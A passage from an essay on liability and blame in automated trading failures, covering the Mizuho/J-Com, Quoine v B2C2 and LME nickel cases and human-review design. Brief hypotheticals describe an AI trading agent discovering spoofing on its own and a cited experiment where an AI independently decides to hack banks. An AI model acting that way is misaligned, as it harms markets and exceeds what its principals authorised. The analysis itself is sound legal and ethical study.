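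Personal penalties make more sense for the people who decide how the check works. A senior manager who receives an audit report has months to respond and can change the limits, the screen and the staffing. Regulators imposed no such penalties in the four cases, so the cases cannot show whether they would have worked better. At Citigroup and the London Metal Exchange, however, managers or auditors learned of weaknesses well before the incidents.

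If regulators fined managers instead of firms, a firm could leave its controls weak and let one executive take the blame. Penalising both works best. But where a firm has not documented who is responsible for a control, as the FCA found in some of the firms it reviewed, a regulator will struggle to prove which manager should have fixed it.

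## Who bears the loss, and whose knowledge counts in court?

A regulator's fine does not compensate a firm that lost money on a bad trade. To recover its loss, the firm has to sue someone. In the three disputes below, the firms sued the exchange or trading platform. In each, people tried to stop or undo trades that had already begun or finished.

### Mizuho Securities and the J-Com order

On 8 December 2005, shares in the staffing firm J-Com began trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. An employee of the broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for ¥610,000 but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. J-Com had issued only 14,500 shares. The terminal displayed a warning that the price was beyond the limit, and the employee dismissed it by pressing Enter twice. Mizuho tried to cancel the order, but a bug in the exchange's software prevented it.

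The times below come from the Tokyo High Court's ruling, which Sumida translated into German, with a commentary, in *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:27:56 | Mizuho's order enters the market |
| About 9:28 | Exchange staff see the order and suspect a mistake |
| 9:29:21 | Mizuho tries to cancel, after 1,822 shares have traded |
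| 9:30:39 | The exchange phones Mizuho about the order |
| 9:31:29 | Sales pass the number of shares that exist |
| 9:33:25 | Sales reach 43,535 shares, three times the number that exist |
| 9:35:43 | Mizuho starts entering purchases to use up its own sell order |
| 9:37:17 | Mizuho finishes |
| 9:37:25 | The exchange phones Mizuho to say it will halt trading |

Mizuho lost about ¥40 billion. The exchange's staff noticed the order almost at once, but those watching the market could not halt trading themselves. According to SOFTIC's *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013), a set of seminar notes on the appeal, they had to refer the matter to another group, and an executive officer had the power to approve a halt. One employee raised the possibility of a halt. Others doubted it was needed, because it would stop everyone else from trading and they expected Mizuho to cancel the order.

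In July 2013 the High Court ruled on the bug and the late halt separately. The exchange's contract with Mizuho required the exchange to provide a system that could process cancellations, and it had not done so. But the contract excused the exchange from paying for any loss unless it had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, which the court defined as failing to prevent harm that was easy to foresee and easy to avoid. The bug had caused no trouble for more than five years, and the two sides disagreed about whether anyone could have found it, so Mizuho could not prove gross negligence over the bug.

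The court judged the failure to halt trading differently. The exchange had the power to halt trading to protect investors and the public, so the court held that it had a duty to use that power properly. By about 9:33:30, its staff could easily have seen that Mizuho had sold far more shares than it could deliver. Allowing time to carry out the halt, the court decided that the exchange should have stopped trading by 9:35 and was grossly negligent in not doing so.

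Mizuho lost about ¥15 billion after 9:35. The court made Mizuho bear 30% of this loss because its employee had confused the price with the quantity and the firm had no limit on the number of shares in an order and no second check after a warning. The court ordered the exchange to pay about ¥10.7 billion. The Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals in 2015, according to Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2015).

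Although the court divided the later losses 70–30 in Mizuho's favour, Mizuho bore almost three-quarters of the total. It had to absorb everything it lost before 9:35, even though a working cancel function would have stopped the order at 1,822 shares. Moving the deadline by a minute could have changed the award by billions of yen, and Sumida finds the court's reasons for choosing 9:35 unclear.

Legal scholars disagreed about how much of the loss Mizuho should bear. Yanaga (2013), in *システム開発・運用と重過失*, compared Mizuho to a patient who injures himself by accident and is then harmed further by bad hospital treatment. A court would not reduce the hospital's liability just because the patient had caused the first injury. Senzu (2013), in *証券取引所が取引参加者に対して負う責任*, commented on an earlier ruling that gave Mizuho the same 30% share and thought the share was too low. He compared Mizuho to a homeowner who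 starts a fire through gross negligence and then complains that the firefighters were slow.

The hospital comparison fits the period after 9:35 better, because Mizuho had already tried repeatedly to cancel the order. But a patient normally tells the doctor what is wrong. When the exchange phoned at 9:32, Mizuho replied only that it was taking measures, and it waited until after 9:35 to explain that the cancellation had failed. Some reduction in damages therefore seems fair, though the court based it on Mizuho's order and controls rather than on this call.

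In January 2006, new rules gave the person in charge of supervising trading the power to halt it in an emergency. This gave the decision to someone much closer to the people who had first seen the order.

### Quoine v B2C2: a reversal the next morning

The J-Com case concerned stopping trades. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whether people could reverse trades that programs had already completed.

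Quoine ran a cryptocurrency platform and was also its main market maker, continually offering to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program that placed these offers. The program stopped placing new offers, and the supply of orders ran down over six days. The platform's software then wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

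The best available price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program was running without supervision. The firm's director, Maxime Boonen, had written a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether into the program for when it had too few other orders to work from. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. The program sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price, for 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine's chief technology officer found out the next day and cancelled all 13 trades.

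Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible" once the platform had notified the user. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that let it cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but it had posted the statement without telling users that their terms had changed. The court added that the clause would not have helped anyway, because it covered prices that differed from what a user had intended, and B2C2's program had quoted exactly the price Boonen gave it.

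### Whose knowledge did the court examine?

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew about the mistake. If the other party ought to have known but didn't, a court may set the contract aside only if that party behaved unconscionably. Neither B2C2 nor the customers knew about the trades when their programs made them, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

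The majority considered the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so its behaviour reflected choices he had already made. The court asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit that mistake. It accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had thought a trade at that price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen.

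Knowledge acquired after the programming can also count, up to the moment of the trade. If a B2C2 employee had looked at the screen on 19 April, realised that Quoine's system had failed, and left the program running to profit from the failure, the court would have taken that knowledge into account. Failing to stop a program can therefore have legal consequences even if the person holding the veto had no part in designing it.

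Under this test, a firm that leaves its program unattended overnight is in a better position than one whose employee sees the other side's mistake and does nothing, because nobody at the first firm learns of the mistake. The court limited this advantage by treating a deliberate refusal to see the obvious as actual knowledge, but a firm that simply has nobody on duty still benefits.

Boonen reacted the next morning with an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Because he sent it after the trades, it could not show he knew about a mistake when they took place. The majority also found that the customers' mistake concerned how the platform would work, not the terms of the trades. It refused to give the parties "another last look" at the prices, because they had agreed to trade automatically and had not negotiated a right to review the results.

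One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented on the question of mistake. He thought courts should be able to correct a sufficiently fundamental mistake even if it did not concern a term of the contract. He also argued that they could consider whether a party behaved unconscionably by trying to keep the benefit after discovering the mistake. On his approach, what people understood the next morning would matter, because B2C2 had to decide then whether to insist on keeping the bitcoin.

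Mance's approach seems fairer on these facts, since it is hard to see why B2C2 should profit so much from a forgotten password change. But his approach makes completed trades less certain, and other people may already have relied on them. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Platforms also have a simple remedy under the majority's approach. They can write a clear power to cancel trades into their terms and tell users about it.

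Quoine rescued its customers by reversing the trades, but the reversal broke its contract with B2C2 and made it liable for damages. The trial judge declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because the price had since risen so much.

The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, so the ruling leaves open whose knowledge counts when an AI trading agent makes the contract. Such an agent may respond differently to the same input. The people who built its model may know nothing about the market it trades in, so their state of mind would reveal little about a particular order. A court might look instead at the person who set the agent's goal or approved the trade.

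### Why could the London Metal Exchange cancel its trades?

The London Metal Exchange reversed far more trades than Quoine did and won in court. In the nickel crisis described earlier, it halted trading and four hours later, at 12:15 p.m., announced that it was cancelling the day's trades, according to Freshfields' *The English Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of LME nickel crisis claims*. Insurance Journal (2023) valued these trades at $12 billion. The hedge fund Elliott claimed $456 million in lost profits, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed $15 million.

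Elliott and Jane Street could not bring an ordinary claim for damages. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains that the law protects a recognised exchange from such claims when it acts as a regulator, though claims under human rights law remain possible. They therefore sought judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, and argued that the exchange had interfered with their property.

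The High Court held in November 2023 that the exchange could cancel trades in exceptional circumstances without consulting traders first. Elliott appealed and lost. City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024) quotes the Court of Appeal's finding that the law required the exchange to have a power to cancel trades after extreme price movements. The court accepted that Elliott's trades counted as property, but Elliott had acquired them subject to that power. Cancelling them therefore did not infringe its rights, as Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025.

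The London Metal Exchange had the power to cancel trades, which was the main difference from *Quoine*. Traders on the exchange acquired contracts that it might undo in an emergency, while traders on Quoine's platform acquired contracts that Quoine had described as irreversible. How quickly people acted mattered less, since the exchange cancelled some trades many hours after they took place, and Quoine's terms would have prevented a reversal even one minute after the platform had notified the user.

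The courts also gave the exchange considerable discretion because it had a public duty to keep its market orderly. Quoine, by contrast, was a private company trying to escape the consequences of its own error, and it had a commercial interest in the trading as its platform's main market maker.

Jane Street objected that traders should be able to rely on deals they make in good faith, and that an exchange should cancel them only after rigorous analysis (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). The objection is serious because a power to cancel protects traders who would lose from extreme prices at the expense of those who would gain, who may have done nothing wrong. The exchange won in court, but its FCA fine shows that it had not handled the crisis well.

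The Tokyo Stock Exchange could have had a similar power in 2005. The High Court mentioned a rule for undoing trades after a failed cancellation as one possible safeguard, but left the choice to the exchange. Such a rule might have spared Mizuho most of its loss, at the expense of the buyers.

### Can a program's trades show a guilty mind?

Liability under market abuse law sometimes depends on what a person intended as well as what they knew. In the United States, it is a crime to spoof futures markets by placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. A spoofer might place large buy orders to push the price up, sell at the higher price, and then cancel the buy orders.

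Ordinary trading programs also cancel most of their orders, so cancellations alone prove little. Prosecutors can look at what the trader intended the program to do. In 2015, a US jury convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted a program that would act "like a decoy". As in *Quoine*, the evidence concerned a human decision made before the program started trading.

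Similarly, one of Japan's bans on manipulation applies only if the trader had the purpose of inducing others to trade. In the Courts of Japan's *課徴金納付命令決定取消請求事件* (2025), a trader argued that it had no such purpose and challenged a ¥684 million penalty for trading in the last 30 seconds before 3 p.m. one day in 2013. The court rejected the challenge. A program could place all its orders within 30 seconds, before a supervisor understood what was happening, so any evidence of purpose would have to come from the program's design and instructions.

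Under British civil rules, a program's orders may count as manipulation if they give other traders a false impression of supply or demand, even if nobody meant to mislead anyone. Intention matters for the main criminal offences, so an AI trading agent that discovered spoofing by itself could expose its user to a civil penalty without anyone having the state of mind needed for a crime.

A person who approves an order could supply the missing intention if they understood the scheme. They would not if they approved one of the spoofer's large orders without seeing the rest, because each order looks like a normal purchase and only the pattern is deceptive. The firm's record of what was on the screen could therefore help convict or clear the approver.

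Failing to stop a program is weaker evidence of an intention to deceive, because a supervisor who overlooks the pattern of orders may only be careless. If the supervisor recognises the pattern and leaves the program running because it is profitable, a court could more easily infer that they intended to deceive. Colleagues' messages warning about the orders would be important evidence of what the supervisor knew.

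### An executive whose agent sells the company's shares

Insider dealing means trading on inside information, which is information that is not public and would affect the price if it were. A legal article on Mondaq describes a hypothetical AI agent that decides to sell £100,000 of shares in its user's employer. The sale makes financial sense, but the user has inside information.

Under the UK Market Abuse Regulation, a user can break the law without pressing the sell button if inside information influenced the trade, even indirectly. Suppose an executive tells an agent to keep employer shares below 25% of a £1 million portfolio. The executive holds just under £250,000 of these shares and moves £200,000 of cash to another account. The shares now make up about 31% of the remaining portfolio, so the agent sells about £50,000 of shares to get back to 25%. The sale may be innocent if the executive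 needed the cash for a house. But it may be insider dealing if the executive knew that next week's results would be bad and moved the cash to trigger the sale, even though the instruction to the agent never changed.

An approval step can make the executive's position worse. If the agent asks for permission and the executive agrees while knowing about the bad results, the sale depends on a new decision by someone with inside information. It would be hard to show that the information played no part, even if the agent had proposed the sale for good reasons unrelated to the results.

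Staying silent is safer only if the executive was already committed to the sale. The regulation can protect a trade that fulfills a genuine obligation the executive had before learning the information. An order already lodged with a broker may qualify, but an instruction to "sell if my exposure gets too high" may not, because the executive could have withdrawn it at any time. If it doesn't, a court might see the executive's failure to stop the agent as a choice to let it sell.

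Using the veto can also be illegal. Suppose the executive learns that another company is about to make a generous takeover bid, and cancels a sale that is already with the broker. The regulation prohibits using inside information to cancel an existing order, so this may be insider dealing even though no shares change hands. Stopping the agent before it creates an order may not be insider dealing, so the executive's legal position could depend on whether the agent sent its order a few seconds before the veto or was stopped before sending it.

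In the United States, Rule 10b5-1 can protect an insider's trades if they follow a fixed formula or are chosen by another person who has no inside information, provided the insider keeps no influence over whether, when or how they happen. An executive who can approve or stop each sale has kept that influence, so a veto can remove the protection. Britain has no identical protection, but its rules also distinguish between a plan settled in advance and one the executive can still change.

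Giving up the veto does not help if the agent has the inside information. A finance director's AI assistant may have read the unpublished results, and a separate trading agent could get them through shared memory or files. The firm has to keep the two systems apart, and even then the director could influence the trading agent by changing its instructions or moving money.

Senior executives are also barred from most trading during closed periods, such as the weeks before results, even if they have no inside information in some cases. A limit that stops the agent from trading in those periods is a better safeguard for them than approving each trade, provided the limit is set before they learn anything sensitive and they cannot lift it themselves.

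## Is it fair to hold the last person in the chain responsible?

The courts in these disputes looked at contracts, rules and what people knew. A firm that has lost money on a bad order also has to decide whether the person who approved it deserves blame, and no contract settles that. Faas, Uth and colleagues explain in *Don't blame me* (2026) that moral responsibility typically requires that a person's actions contributed to the outcome and that they understood the situation well enough. Most people would add that the person must have had a reasonable chance to act differently.

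### Three people approve the same bad order

In the earlier example, a program turned a $500,000 sale into a $5 million one. The order passes every automatic limit, so only the person who approves it can catch the mistake. Suppose Nora, Owen and Ruth, who work at different funds, each approve an order like this.

Nora has six orders to check that morning and ten minutes for each. Her screen shows the manager's $500,000 instruction beside the order, and she approves the order without reading either figure. She has the power to stop the sale, the facts in front of her and plenty of time, so it is fair to blame her. How much blame she deserves depends on whether this is a single lapse or her usual practice.

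Owen has the same screen but gets 120 orders an hour. Checking one takes 40 seconds, so he can check 90 and must approve or refuse the other 30 unread. Refusing them all would stop a quarter of the fund's trading. He could have checked the bad order only by leaving another unread, so it is unfair to blame him for missing it unless something about it should have caught his eye. His earlier conduct matters more. If he had known for weeks that he could not keep up and told nobody, he shares the blame. If he warned his manager and the manager left the workload as it was, most of the blame is the manager's.

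Ruth has time and notices that the order looks too big. She also knows that the last two people who stopped a trade on that desk lost their bonuses, because the trades would have made money. She approves the order. She had as much control and knowledge as Nora, but acting on them might have cost her $40,000. If undoing $4.5 million of unwanted sales costs 0.5%, her silence cost the fund $22,500. It is a lot to ask someone to give up $40,000 to save an employer $22,500, though most people would expect her to speak up if the error threatened $10 million of pensioners' savings. She is also more to blame if she had a safer option, such as phoning the manager to confirm the amount.

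Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, list "lacking courage" among the ways human oversight fails. One of their cases is the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. The alarm system reported a fire without giving its exact location. The employee on duty, working alone on his third day in the job, sent a guard to look, but the guard climbed the wrong stairs. Instead of calling the fire brigade, the employee then rang his manager, who did not answer. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the brigade. Chiodo and colleagues attribute the call to the manager to a lack of courage, but they also list poor training and support, which seem the better explanation for someone so new.

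### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) makes the best-known argument against blaming the last person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had also known about problems with a pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators contributed to the accident, but she objects that "human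 error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the errors of designers and managers.

The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 is a harder case. The car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before it, according to Chiodo and colleagues. Uber's software had also disabled the car's emergency braking. The driver was looking down, allegedly at her phone, so she was probably partly to blame. But she had sat for 19 minutes with nothing to do except watch, which people do badly, and she bore both the criminal and the civil liability.

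The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer. Elish notes that investigators had spent months on the causes before the story came out. She expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident, when the operator is the only person visible. The early press reports about Citigroup's trader, which got the nature of the mistake wrong, fit this pattern, but the official outcome does not, because the regulators fined the firm and no individual.

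### Can a human check make a system less safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green objects to the policies themselves. Many laws let a government use a risky algorithm if a person oversees it. If people cannot oversee the algorithm as the law intends, the requirement reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without solving the problem that worried legislators.

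Michigan used a program to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, and an audit found that 93% of the fraud findings it made without human review were wrong. When a person reviewed the case, 44% were still wrong (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023, *Humans in the Loop*). The reviewers made a big difference, but a program whose fraud findings are wrong 44% of the time even after review is not fit for use.

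Green writes about governments, but a trading firm could make the same mistake by treating an approval step as a reason to spend less on hard blocks. As a remedy, he wants agencies or their suppliers to test whether people can work with an algorithm before anyone adopts it. A firm could do this by planting errors in the approval queue before it lets an agent trade.

Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that a firm with enough reviewers to check every decision properly would not need the automation, because the reviewers could make the decisions themselves. That is too strong for trading, where checking a $5 million sale takes a minute and working out what to sell may take a week. He argues more convincingly that the people who design the review process have the power and should therefore bear the responsibility.

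### Is there sometimes nobody to blame?

Suppose an AI trading agent loses $3 million on a series of unexpected trades. Its developers tested it carefully, the manager gave it a sensible goal, and the reviewer saw only ordinary orders. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises the four types that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. In a culpability gap, no one can be blamed. In moral and public accountability gaps, no one can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, no one is in a position to prevent it.

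A firm can do the most about the last of these gaps, by making someone responsible for the agent's total position before trading starts. It can narrow the accountability gaps by keeping good records. A culpability gap may need no remedy. If everyone took reasonable care, the loss was bad luck, and the firm can compensate its clients without blaming anyone. The danger is that the firm will blame the reviewer anyway, because the reviewer is the easiest person to identify.

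In ordinary trading failures, there are usually too many people who could be blamed. At Citigroup, they included the trader, two monitoring teams and whoever left out the hard block.

### The case for naming one person

Supporters of a named decision maker can accept much of this and still want a name on every order. If five people could stop an order, each may assume that another has checked it, whereas a person who knows the decision is theirs has a reason to look. Blame can also deter careless habits, though it may not prevent an honest slip. If Nora usually approved orders unread, for example, blame could change that.

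Clients who lose money also want someone to question. A person can explain a decision, admit a mistake and apologise, but a client may not find an acceptable reason in a program's log of what it did. Elish herself considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because a machine cannot answer to society in the same way.

Finally, someone who accepts a senior trader's authority and pay has agreed to answer for the desk's orders, much as an airline captain does. The American aviation rule that Elish quotes makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. This argument is weaker when the job comes with responsibility but not authority, or when the firm doubles the workload after the person has signed the contract.

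Answering for a decision is different from deserving blame for it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend what they call strict moral answerability. On this view, the person in charge of an AI agent owes the people affected an explanation even if that person did nothing wrong, because the role gave them an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Owen could therefore deserve no punishment and still owe the fund's clients an honest account of how the order got through.

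Baum and colleagues focus mainly on the person who sets an agent's goals, its limits and when it should ask for help, since nobody can usefully review each of its small actions. For an agent that trades all day, that person may be better to name as the decision maker than whoever clicked on the last order.

### Hired for one job, blamed for another

Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons why a law might put a human in the loop, seven of which apply readily to trading. The trading examples here are not from their paper.

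| Purpose of the human | Example in trading | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Catch an extra zero | Information, time and the power to change or stop the order |
| Provide a backstop | Take over when the program fails | A working stop button and practice in using it |
| Justify decisions | Tell a client why the fund sold | Insight into the program's reasons, but no power over it |
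| Carry liability | Answer for a loss | Nothing, unless the blame is to be fair |
| Stand in | Show that the firm has done something about the risk | To be there |
| Add friction | Slow the program down | To take time |
| Keep a job | Protect traders from replacement | To be there |

The other two purposes are to protect the dignity of people affected by a decision and to help users deal with the system. One person often serves several purposes at once. Crootof and colleagues mention requiring human approval of individual trades as a way to slow high-frequency trading, and a reviewer could fully serve that purpose without ever spotting a mistake.

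Suppose a fund hires a reviewer because its clients like to hear that a person approves every trade. It gives her 15 seconds per order, does not show her the manager's instructions, and bases her bonus on how quickly she clears the queue. When a $5 million error gets through, the fund concludes in its internal report that she failed to catch it, even though it hired her to reassure clients. What a firm measured before a failure is good evidence of the job it wanted done. The fund was not paying her to catch errors if it tracked the length of the queue every day but never tested how many errors she caught.

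Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for someone who takes the blame without any real ability to affect the outcome. They accept that holding a person responsible can be legitimate if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Nora meets these conditions, unlike Owen.

The US Navy's response to the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain shows how severe the mismatch can be. Ten sailors died when the ship collided with another vessel. A new navigation system had let the crew transfer steering from one station to another without realising it, and the notice showing which station had control was too small for them to spot. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting its destroyers with a modified version of the same system.

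### How much does a veto contribute to the decision?

Chiodo and colleagues try to define mathematically how much a person contributes to an automated decision. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine, which is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different sets of possible results, and the option of stopping the program does not count as a result. This gives three types of arrangement:

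- Trivial monitoring: the program asks no real questions. It proposes buying 200,000 shares in the carmaker, and the manager can only accept or refuse.
- Endpoint action: the program asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the result. It offers the manager three possible purchases to choose from.
- Involved interaction: the program asks more than one real question, with no fixed limit. It asks how long the fund will hold the shares, does some calculations, asks how much risk is acceptable, and so on.

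By this definition, a pure veto is always trivial monitoring, even if a person must approve every order. "Trivial" describes only the person's contribution to the calculation, and Chiodo and colleagues agree that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. But the definition does expose a weakness of vetoes. A manager who can only accept or refuse a proposal learns little about how the program reached it, and cannot turn a bad purchase into a good one.

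An arrangement can also change from one type to another. Chiodo and colleagues discuss SCHUFA, a German company that sold credit scores to banks. The banks formally decided who got a loan, but they relied so heavily on the scores that the EU's top court treated the scoring itself as an automated decision. The same change happens when a reviewer accepts every trade that the program rates above 80%, because a line of code could apply that rule.

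Some argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it. When a person only monitors the program or acts only at the end, the record clearly shows what the person did, but the program's reasoning remains hidden. When the person questions the program closely, much more of its reasoning is revealed. But each answer affects the next question, and each question affects how the person thinks, so it becomes hard to tell whose contribution caused a loss.

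This difficulty is real, but it can sometimes be avoided. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, a firm can rerun it with one answer changed and see whether the bad trade disappears. The rerun cannot show how the manager would have answered a different follow-up question, so it settles only some cases. The other end of the trade-off is also less clear than it seems, because a log with a single click shows who approved the order but not who was at fault.

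### How people share out the blame

Experiments suggest that people blame a human more for a team's mistake when the human's colleague is a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people considered a mistake by a two-member team at a bank, such as discrimination against loan applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the story gave no reason to blame one member more than the other. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI. They did this even when they imagined themselves as the human. In the last study, they rated their own responsibility at 56 with an AI colleague and 45 with a human one.

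The best explanation was autonomy, as participants saw the AI as bound by its instructions and the human as free to question them. In Owen's case this would be a mistake, because his workload constrained him almost as tightly as code constrains a program. The participants judged imaginary cases and the studies were not preregistered, but the effect appeared in all four.

People assign blame differently when it is clear who did what. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a person or an AI, told only to make money, independently decided to hack banks. Participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. An AI agent that clearly chose a bad trade by itself might therefore draw more blame than the AI colleague at the bank did.

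People who oversee automated systems seem to judge their own responsibility partly by how much choice they had. Faas and colleagues had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six possible actions, but a support system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Participants could also reject them all, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Those with one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The group with one action did not hold the system's developer more responsible to make up for the difference.

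That group also made the best decisions, because the support system always kept the correct action available, except in the last emergency, when every action led to a crash. A firm could face the same choice between a safer system and a reviewer who feels responsible. Faas and colleagues warn designers against restoring that feeling with pseudo-choices, options that make no real difference. Refusing a trade is a real choice, but it becomes a pseudo-choice if the firm always resubmits refused orders to other reviewers until one accepts.

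### Why a reviewer may approve too much

A wrong veto is easy to see inside the firm. If a reviewer refuses a purchase and the share rises 4%, anyone on the desk can work out the missed profit, and only the reviewer's name is on the refusal. After a wrong approval, the reviewer shares the blame with the people who built the program and the trader who started it, and a small mistake may look like bad luck.

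This changes which orders a reviewer has reason to stop. In the earlier example, a bad trade cost the firm $50,000 and a good one earned $2,000, so the firm should want a veto whenever the chance of a fault is above about 4%. Now suppose that a wrong veto costs the reviewer $1,000 in bonus, and a wrong approval costs $4,000. The reviewer does better personally by approving unless the chance of a fault is above 20%:

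1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 4,000) = 20%

If an order has a 10% chance of being faulty, stopping it is, on average, worth $3,200 to the firm but costs the reviewer $900, compared with $400 for letting it through. A careful and honest reviewer might still stop it, but the firm has given them a financial reason not to.

After a scandal, the reviewer can become too cautious for the firm instead. If a wrong approval now costs the reviewer a job worth $100,000, and nobody minds missed profits any more, the reviewer has reason to refuse any order with even a 1% chance of a fault, although the firm's own threshold is still 4%.

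*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, describes similar pressures in technology companies. These companies reward staff for releases and growth, and their safety reviewers often cannot veto a product. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, as a case where growth and schedules overrode other concerns and whistle-blowers had no protection.

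### Written limits, protected stops and shared responsibility

The easiest remedy is a written description of the role that states which errors the reviewer is there to catch, what information they will have and how many orders they can check in an hour. One model is American railway regulation, which, as Crootof and colleagues explain, requires companies to write down their assumptions about how well people will perform so that they can compare these with what happens in practice. If Owen's fund had written that a reviewer can check 90 orders an hour, it would have been obvious that 120 was too many.

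Firms may describe the role dishonestly, since few would admit to hiring a liability sponge. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter scrutiny for firms that define the role well, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for those that define it inaccurately or refuse to define it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logs of what the operator could see when approving a decision. Such logs would help distinguish Nora's case from Owen's, especially if they also recorded how many orders were waiting.

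Ruth needs protection for stops made in good faith. A firm could promise not to cut anyone's pay for a veto if the person recorded a reason at the time and had nothing personal to gain. It would have to keep that promise even when the veto turns out to be wrong, which will be most of the time. If a reviewer stops ten orders that each have a 10% chance of being faulty, on average nine will have been fine. The firm misses $18,000 in profits on those nine and saves $50,000 on the tenth, for a net gain of $32,000. A bonus scheme that counted only how often the reviewer was right would penalize the reviewer despite that gain.

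The protection should not cover careless refusals, and the firm can use planted errors to find reviewers who refuse too much. The protection also can do little about subtler penalties, such as being passed over for promotion. Charging missed profits to the whole firm instead of the trading desk would help, because Ruth's colleagues would then have less reason to resent her.

Whoever set the workload should also be held responsible. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The courts held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk, and sometimes divided the damages by how long the person had worked for each one. Some legal scholars object that the judges based these rulings on fairness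 to the victims rather than on established principles of causation.

A trading firm could apply the same idea to its own inquiries. Suppose tests with planted errors show that a reviewer misses 10% of bad orders at 60 requests an hour. A manager raises the load to 120, and the reviewer now misses 40%. Out of every 40 misses, 10 would have happened anyway and 30 are due to the workload. Nobody can tell which misses the workload caused, but the firm can attribute three-quarters of the responsibility to the manager's decision. Spreading responsibility can leave everyone with too little of it to care, so the firm should record which manager set the workload, just as it records who reviewed each order.
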